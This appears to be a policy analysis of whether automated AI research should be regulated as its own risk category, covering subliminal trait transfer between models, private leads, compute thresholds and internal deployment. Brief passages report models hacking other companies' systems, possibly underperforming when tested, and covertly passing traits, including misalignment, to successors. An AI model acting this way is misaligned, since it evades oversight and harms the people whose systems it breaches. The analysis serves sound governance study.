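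Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Whether this happens depends on how much of a flaw each generation passes on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000. If the rate doubles with each generation, it reaches about 3% after five generations and 51% after nine. If training instead cuts the rate by a fifth each generation, it falls to about one in 7,500 after nine. With a new generation every six months, nine generations would take four and a half years. Faster research would produce the same result sooner and leave people less time to notice the trend.

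Experiments on "subliminal learning" show one way a model could pass a trait to another model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a person checking the content of the training data would not have found the problem.

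In *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of their work, Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student were developed from the same base model. A successor trained from scratch would therefore not be affected, but one might be if the company kept improving the same base model to avoid long training runs.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to companies that train the whole model. But the same paper notes that the effect appeared reliably in models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. In October, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) still found that students often acquired the teacher's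 trait or a related one.

The experiments show that a model can influence its successors in ways that people would not see in the data, but they are fairly weak evidence that flaws would build up over time. According to Nature Asia's notice of the original study (2026), the mechanism is unclear and traits such as a favourite animal are simple. The experiments also cover only one step from teacher to student, with a trait the researchers chose, whereas the worry is about flaws that grow over many generations. Companies test and correct each new model, which could remove flaws faster than they spread. Anthropic also thinks well-aligned models might find new ways to align their successors, or might stop development if they could not.

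### Power from a private lead

A company has a private lead when its internal models are more capable than anything outsiders can use. Fist and colleagues worry that a large lead could give one company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. They expect the lead to widen because research accelerates, as do Toner and colleagues, but a company can also widen its lead by waiting longer to release its models. If it releases each model a year after finishing it instead of two months after, the public is ten months further behind, even if research is no faster. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company whose best model gave it an advantage in research might keep that model to itself for longer.

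Automation could also concentrate power within the company. Frontier companies now depend on thousands of researchers, any of whom can object, resign or warn outsiders, as many did in the July letter on pacing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if AI did the researchers' work, a handful of people could decide to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities with few checks. Chan, Winter and colleagues extend the argument to governments, where automating key functions could let a leader seize or consolidate power with the cooperation of fewer people.

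There is good evidence that companies hold private leads, because they use their best models internally before releasing them. But these leads can be short, as Astra's quick release showed, and competition gives every company a reason to sell its best model. Fist and colleagues call the risks speculative, but they point out that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm.

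The main doubt is whether a lead in AI research would bring power in other areas. Some workshop participants thought that AI systems able to automate AI research would still need expensive data and adaptation before they could do much in other fields. A company with excellent research agents might then be ahead mainly in building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that checks on power could be easier to preserve if capabilities spread to other companies and countries.

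### Whether loss of control already covers these harms

Opponents of a standalone category can accept that these dangers are real but argue that the first two are ways of losing control of AI, so lawmakers could widen the loss-of-control category instead of creating another. The EU code already lists the autonomous creation of AI models as a possible source of loss of control, and Google assesses research automation together with misalignment. The subtraction test also suggests that loss of understanding is a risk factor, since not understanding the systems would cause no catastrophe if they worked safely. Flawed successors are closer to a hazard, because the research process produces the dangerous system.

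This objection is strong, but widening the category would take more than adding a phrase to a definition. Tests for loss of control mostly examine what a model can do or tends to do, while a comprehension audit examines what the staff know. A model could pass every test for deception even if nobody at the company could explain how it was trained. The wider category would therefore need duties that cover the research process and depend on how much of it a company delegates to AI. A law with those duties would in effect regulate automated research, even under another name.

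Concentration of power is harder to fit into existing categories. The EU code's four specified risks, the harms listed in the three state laws, and OpenAI's tracked categories all omit it. Broadening the loss-of-control category would not help much, because a small group could abuse its power with AI systems that obeyed it perfectly. Supporters of a new category have the better argument on this point.

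However, automated AI research might be the wrong category for addressing the concentration of power. Companies can gain power without automating research, and a common response to a research threshold is tighter security, which gives fewer people access to the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues note that wider access to AI could reduce the concentration of power, though it could also increase other risks. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could misuse poorly designed limits to slow research at every company except one it favoured. Two of the transparency measures that Toner and colleagues discuss would address the problem more directly: disclosing the gap between internal and public models, and protecting employees who report dangerous but legal conduct.

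## Regulating the downstream dangers instead

A lawmaker could take all these dangers seriously and still see no need for a separate category. On the amplifier view, fast research harms people only through some other danger, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control, so a government could guard against those dangers instead.

### The case for working through domains

The best argument for this approach is that a safeguard has to interrupt a particular chain of events. A firm that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders, and a power company can repair its software, but neither would know how to respond to news that AI research had doubled in speed.

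Tests also need a known pathway to harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls for a plausible account of how harm would follow from any capability that triggers burdensome safeguards. The description of the capability should also be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. In a limit eval for biological weapons, a model might coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the amateur succeeded, the company developing the model would have to act as though the danger were real.

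A known pathway also allows analysts to estimate harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for deliberate misuse by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million a year. The paper then adjusts for access, since a model that anyone can download may add more harm than one that a company offers only to trusted customers. A regulator can see which number each safeguard is supposed to change. Anterola and colleagues don't make this kind of estimate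 for automated AI research because they think nobody can yet model how it would lead to harm.

Defences against particular dangers are useful even if the fears about automated research turn out to be wrong. Fist and colleagues want near-term policies to cost little or bring clear benefits even then, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Stronger hospital networks and better preparation for epidemics meet these conditions more easily than a new office that polices the speed of research. A separate category could also duplicate existing duties, as OpenAI's security requirement for self-improvement does.

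Yet authors who supply these premises still tend to include automated research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) organises thresholds by domain, but its domain of autonomous behaviour includes systems that fully automate AI research, partly because such systems could leave less time to deal with other risks. Karnofsky includes AI research among his six "tripwires", and Anterola and colleagues set a threshold for it based on speed.

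Even though Amazon's research threshold is tied to weapons and cyberattacks, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes testing for it with machine-learning engineering problems, since a weapons test would not have shown whether the model could do research. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are closer to the pure amplifier position than any of these authors are.

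### Thresholds for each danger

Domain tests are more mature in cybersecurity than in biology. Evaluators can count how many steps of a 32-step attack a model completes in a simulated company network, and compare the results with decades of records of real attacks. There have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks to learn from. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was still hard for the best models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

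In Anthropic's trials with human participants, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the company's twofold warning level. The later Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model might have given less help if it detected that it was being tested.

Anterola and colleagues could write a common threshold for the speed of AI progress compatible with the wording used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they could not write a usable one for biology. This is awkward for the amplifier view. Speed is easier to measure than biological danger, although measuring speed reveals much less about harm.

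Lists of dangers can also go out of date quickly. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why. The old policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, not as a formal category. Anthropic kept testing for cyber capabilities but had no stated threshold for acting on the results. In April it published its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Fist and colleagues describe as a significant jump in cyber capabilities. If a company full of specialists can drop a danger from its policy two months before it becomes prominent, a legislature is unlikely to list every danger that future models will pose.

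AI systems that could do research in many fields might create many different dangers, and Karnofsky uses their ability to do AI research as an early warning for all of them. This would work badly if the first automated researchers were good at improving AI and poor at everything else, but it gives some protection against dangers nobody has thought of, which a list of known domains does not.

Faster research could also worsen an existing weakness of domain thresholds. Some companies judge a new model by the risk it adds to what people can already do with available tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing. A company that released a slightly better model every week could add a lot of risk this way. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year would solve this problem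 without a separate category for automated research.

### Thresholds based on training compute

A general capability threshold doesn't require a list of dangers. It is usually set by the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's law covers models above 10^26. Developers can estimate the total before training, so they and the regulator can know which rules will apply before there is a model to test.

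According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, training compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. A high compute threshold also automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) added that regulators could use compute to predict roughly how large an advance a planned model would be, but saw growing evidence that companies were moving away from the kind of training that allowed such predictions.

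Automated research would weaken the link between compute and capability further. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the capability needs only 10^26 operations after *t* years, where

3^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The table repeats the calculation for the EU's threshold and for faster research.

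| Pace of algorithmic progress | Time until 10^26 operations are enough | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (3× a year) | 25 months | 50 months |
| Twice as fast (9× a year) | 13 months | 25 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 months | 5 months |

After that, another developer could train an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, while California requires only an annual reassessment.

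To keep covering equally dangerous models, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds a year if algorithms improved at the ordinary pace. If they improved twice as fast, it would have to fall by eight ninths, which would take California's from 10^26 to about 10^25 in one year. A regulator would then have to supervise many more developers, most of them far behind the frontier. It would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving to decide how far to lower the threshold, and the companies automating their research hold much of that information. So even a compute threshold works better if companies have to report on their research.

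Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that some capable models already fell below the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger ones at programming, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when given more computing time per answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

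They also ask what should happen if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. A law could cover the successor because of its origin, but someone would then have to decide how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from people.

### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A regulator can approve a drug once because the drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

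This suits automated research better than a rule about models, because a company uses many models at once to do the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming, even though the two could be dangerous together.

Their approach also avoids having to decide when a model that changes every week counts as a new one. A company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever it called that decision.

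California's law is a hybrid, because its largest duties depend on both training compute and the developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider hybrid rules of this general kind a sensible intermediate step. A Lawfare article reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to companies that spend much less. The most they offer is a large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Automated research would make the problem worse if it allowed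 a company to do for $50 million what now costs $1 billion.

An entity-based trigger also determines only which companies a law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies must do, and the possibilities they mention range from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. A law could cover all frontier developers without addressing how fast their research is going. Supporters of a standalone category could adopt the same trigger and attach their own duties to it, so the trigger does not favour either side.

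### Models that stay inside the company

Many existing duties begin when a company releases a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only at that point. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could argue that three months of work by research agents was still part of development.

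In Europe, developers must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. They think the AI Act applies to most models that companies use internally, but nobody has tested this interpretation.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that rules triggered by public release do not address the risks of automated research, because companies use their best models internally first. Fist and colleagues add that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models hacked into other companies' systems in July.

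Internal models may also need more scrutiny than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and that internal systems can have permission to edit code or launch training runs. These systems also change constantly. In one example, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model's capabilities may have changed substantially, although the company judged each change too small to report.

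A government could close much of this gap without calling automated research a danger. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest requiring independent evaluators to test models before internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, is milder. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the government periodic summaries, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

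Such duties need a clear starting point, but internal use often grows gradually. Kwon and Casper suggest basing that point on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would find this hard to verify. A limit on how much computing power a model may use before its assessment would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators also have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. New York's law requires large developers to register, but the register will not list their internal models.

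Even a well-timed domain test may measure the wrong thing about an internal model. In the formula for expected harm, a model that criminals cannot reach adds almost no attempts and therefore almost no harm. It could pass a misuse review on that basis and then be used for six months to help build a successor that the company intends to sell. To account for this, the review would have to cover what the model was for, so the assessment would again include automated research.

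### How much the repairs achieve

Company-wide risk assessment fixes more of these failures than any other measure. Anthropic's policy provides for a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that the company thinks poses significant additional risks. Such a report can examine several models together, include their use in research and cover dangers that are on nobody's list, and its timing doesn't depend on a release date. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that Anthropic largely assesses itself, since it decides what to redact and brings in outside reviewers only under narrow conditions. A law could require outside review of every report and give the reviewers the underlying evidence.

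If regulators had these reports, earlier tests and a trigger based on spending, they would no longer depend on public release or training compute to find out what the largest developers were doing. More frequent tests would restore some of the warning time lost to faster research. None of these substantial improvements requires a separate category.

Rules on downstream dangers would do less about small developers that catch up cheaply, and they cannot make a vaccine factory work faster. Tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities also would not reveal that a company's staff no longer understood its research, or that a few executives had gained a dangerous private lead.

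### Letting research speed tighten the other rules

A middle course would regulate each danger in its own domain but tighten all the rules as research sped up. Faster progress would require more frequent tests, earlier warning thresholds and safeguards ready sooner. Automated research would not itself count as a catastrophic risk, and companies could do it without breaching any limit. Health and cybersecurity agencies would receive new estimates of when dangerous models might arrive, and could bring forward their own work.

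Anterola and colleagues provide much of the reasoning for this scheme, though they do not propose it. They argue that faster AI progress could justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it would increase the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and job losses. A rule for tightening safety measures would therefore not have to separate the effect of automation on progress from the effect of extra chips or staff.

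The rule could work on a sliding scale. Suppose a company normally tests its models every three months, and the rule divides that interval by the company's speed relative to an agreed baseline. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, so the company would have to test every two months at the low end and roughly every month at the high end. The two sides would then be arguing over a few extra tests rather than whether the rule applied.

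A false alarm would do fairly little harm, so the tightening could also begin early. Anterola and colleagues set their threshold at five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. They calculated that Anthropic's models gained 16 points on a capability index in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 a year in the baseline period, or 2.7 times the baseline rate, which is well below their threshold. A sliding scale with the same baseline would already have cut a three-month testing interval to about five weeks. It would still have reacted late, because the index shows an acceleration only once the improved model exists.

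This scheme keeps the main advantage of the amplifier approach, that every safeguard addresses a known danger, and it gives regulators a reason to collect data on research speed. But that speed is still hard to measure, and companies would have an incentive to underreport it. The scheme would also do little about a loss of understanding at today's pace, because safeguards would tighten only if research sped up.

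The hardest case for the scheme is a safeguard that cannot be ready on the shorter schedule. If a company's research is moving so fast that it must have protection against theft in six months, but building that protection takes two years, the company can comply only by delaying the model that needs it. If the law enforces the deadline, it limits the pace of AI research even though it has no separate risk category for automated research. If the law grants an extension whenever research moves too fast, the safeguards will be missing when they are most needed.

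## Objections about speculation, overreach and company interest

Critics raise three political objections to any rule that slows AI research, whether openly or through its deadlines. They say that the danger is speculative, that the rule would reach far beyond the companies that prompted it, and that those companies want it for their own benefit. They often make these objections together, but each depends on different evidence.

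### Speculation

No company has automated all of its research, and the automation so far has not caused a catastrophe. Some critics conclude that legislators can't write a sensible rule for an event nobody has observed. Others add that working on imagined dangers takes time away from real ones.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the view of AI underlying the fear. They think utopian and dystopian accounts both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, worries that guarding against insignificant dangers could hold back innovation, including work that would make AI safer, and distract people from more serious dangers.

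Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI system that understood the risks of creating a more capable successor would have a reason not to create one, since the successor might not share its goals. He told Lawfare that if AI systems recognise this risk early enough, the danger is "somewhat lower" than the standard story about self-improvement suggests. But this argument applies mainly to systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, and at AI companies, people order the research and AI agents carry it out.

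In 2024, Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They were not writing about automated research, but hearings on it could have the same effect, since a company under legal scrutiny for how its chatbot treats teenagers might prefer to discuss superintelligence.

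Lawmakers have limited attention, but one law doesn't always displace another. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. Congress passes far fewer laws on technology, so displacement is a more serious concern there.

The amount of evidence a regulator needs before acting on an unprecedented danger varies by field. In a 1980 case about benzene, the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to find a "significant risk" before tightening a limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be too small, while one in a thousand might well be enough. But the agency could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. The 1992 Rio Declaration allows action on less evidence when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible. It says that a lack of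 full scientific certainty is then no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For new medicines, the company must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Research on automated AI doesn't provide the kind of number the benzene opinion discussed. Fist and colleagues examined the three claims that the employees' letter on pacing makes without specific justification. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to full automation. The claims that full automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments, which Fist and colleagues could not rule out.

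The evidence of acceleration was contradictory in August. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up. METR's later estimate strengthened the case for an acceleration, but only at one company. Observers who agree on the facts can still disagree about what they mean. Toner and colleagues note that some people see today's use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use.

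Cautious assumptions do have reputable support, however. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, although the underlying estimates are uncertain. Even Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, expects automation to matter. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026, he asks policymakers to keep "the hysterics to a minimum" but thinks the debate should be about how automation will happen, no longer whether it will. In one of his less dramatic scenarios, annual efficiency gains rise by only a fifth, from 400% to 480%. His cautious forecast in the sequel is that noticeably better models will arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four.

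This evidence is enough to justify preparation under the Rio standard if the preparation is cheap. The conditional ("if-then") rules that Fist and colleagues favour would keep early costs low. They add that waiting is also risky, because a government surprised by AI-driven disruption might resort to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

An if-then rule doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to choose the threshold before the event. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought AI might reach any threshold set now and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". How much such a mistake matters depends on what the threshold triggers.

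### Overreach

A rule aimed at a handful of companies could also catch a university group whose students use coding agents, or a volunteer improving an open-source model. Some of the researchers in the interview study thought that enforcing a red line would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, as saying that the latest proposal from Anthropic's chief executive "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

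In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball doubts that officials could design standards that improve on what AI companies already do, and thinks an attempt would probably make safety and security worse. He also argues that advanced AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he was mainly concerned about getting locked into a poor arrangement that brings about the future people want to avoid.

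But Ball supports transparency duties and expects that independent experts will soon need to verify what the companies report. The overreach objection is therefore easier to judge separately for a duty to report, a safeguard that applies only above a threshold, and a ban.

A simple calculation shows how much the type of duty matters. A measure is worth its cost when

chance of catastrophe × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost

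The table uses invented costs and assumes a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe at which each measure would break even.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $20 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional safeguard, once triggered | $5 billion | 20% | 2.5% |
| Ban | $400 billion | 80% | 50% |

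On these numbers, the chance of catastrophe must be 250 times as high to justify a ban as to justify a reporting duty. The conditional safeguard should be judged by the chance people would estimate after a company had crossed the threshold, which will be higher than today's estimate if the threshold is well chosen.

**Reporting.** Ball estimates that auditors' fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. The same proportion of that would be at most $65 million. Small companies would pay a larger share of their revenue if much of the cost were fixed. A fixed compliance cost of $2 million, for example, would be 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.4% for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but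 40% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. An exemption based on revenue or research spending would remove most of this problem and also spare universities.

Reports are also of limited use if nobody checks them. Ball compares the present system to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts but provided for no auditors. In February 2026, within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken SB 53. Ball takes no position on the allegation, but points out that there was no trusted institution to settle it.

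**Conditional safeguards.** The burden of a conditional safeguard is harder to predict because it depends on the threshold and on how long the safeguard lasts. For example, Kahn reports that OpenAI voluntarily paused parts of its training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face hack, and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. This was expensive, but OpenAI still released its Astra model in early September. Fist and colleagues think AI could improve much faster than it does today even under a deliberately paced system. The main danger of overreach with these safeguards is that a badly chosen threshold would stop harmless work.

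A ban on automated research would sacrifice the most, including safety work. Fist and colleagues cite an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. A ban that covered all AI-run research would have prevented this experiment, whereas a reporting duty would only have required Anthropic to disclose it.

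The calculation also shows why people disagree so strongly about a ban. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion needs only a 0.5% chance of it to justify a ban. But if companies abroad carried on and the ban prevented 40% of the harm instead of 80%, a $1 trillion catastrophe would have to be certain for the ban to break even.

Sacks opposes creating an AI regulator, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He predicts that it would cause long queues for approval and put America at a disadvantage to China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. This weakens the claim that China will not regulate AI, but labelling rules do not slow research. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence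 explosion is years away and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. If so, there may be less of a race than Sacks fears, but one interview isn't enough to establish China's intentions.

Some advocates of a pause accept that foreign competition is a serious problem. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The competition argument is strong against a permanent ban by one country and weaker against a safeguard that delays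 development by a few weeks. It is weak against confidential reporting, unless the reports leak technical secrets.

Exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule on automated research could leave those models to other laws, because their danger comes mainly from misuse.

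### Company interest

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about self-improving AI because it makes their products sound powerful, and that they support rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't. Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an effort to bend rules or regulators to its own advantage.

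Sacks repeated the charge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law on 30 November 2026 that would require risk assessments, independent audits and a waiting period before a new model could help to build the next. He called the plan obvious "regulatory capture" and said that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

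Critics on the left are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, sees competing interests and hubristic predictions mixed with legitimate worries. Some of the more sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors, while academics answer to reviewers.

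Noah and Sacks distrust the same companies, but Noah wants someone else to write the rules, while Sacks wants to rely on product liability and market pressure. So even if the charge of self-interest is true, it doesn't show whether automated research should be regulated.

In August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. SB 53 fits this description. A waiting period, unlike an audit, is not a fixed cost. It is most burdensome for a company that has a better model and wants to use it in research, and it doesn't burden a business that customises someone else's model.

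Sacks has a stronger case about the future, because a falling compute threshold would gradually bring smaller companies under rules written for the largest ones. A threshold based on spending would avoid much of this.

Kahn argues that regulated industries can remain competitive, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that the two can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars. Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Heavy rules could increase that concentration, though having no rules would not remove its cause.

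Anthropic supported SB 53. The Decoder reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found Sacks's criticism "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues. OpenAI opposed the law, and asked California to strengthen it only after its own models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's opposition would be hard to explain if the law had obviously favored large companies. Its later request is ambiguous, since a company that already has to follow a rule may want its competitors to face a tougher one.

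The stock market's reaction is also ambiguous. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's plan. Investors may have expected the law to protect the company, or they may have been relieved that its voluntary commitments were so modest.

In September, Sacks proposed a test of whether Anthropic and OpenAI were sincere in their warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to ask for nothing in return. In his view, they wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability.

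Product liability is a weak substitute for rules on research. It compensates people after they have been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Constantin notes that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December, so victims will not have to prove negligence. But liability applies mainly to products that reach the market, and a model used only inside a company to train its successor might never become a product.

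The suggestion that companies should slow down voluntarily is harder to dismiss. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure is a reason for joint action, but a company can still make some sacrifice first. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

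Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 12 weeks, and by less if older models continued the research in the meantime. He compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

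The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has proposed a rule that would disadvantage the leader much more. As Willison quotes him, the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but the second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one. Still, his proposal would reduce the leader's private advantage, which a law written to protect the leader would not do.

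**Employees' motives.** At the latest count, 1,386 employees had signed the statement on pacing. Many probably own shares in their companies, so they have a financial interest, but a slowdown could reduce the value of those shares. A copy of the list saved in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. People who wanted to advertise their employer's technology would have had little reason to hide their names.

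Some employees went further than the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Calling a model too dangerous to release may make it seem more impressive, but stopping training would threaten the company's business.

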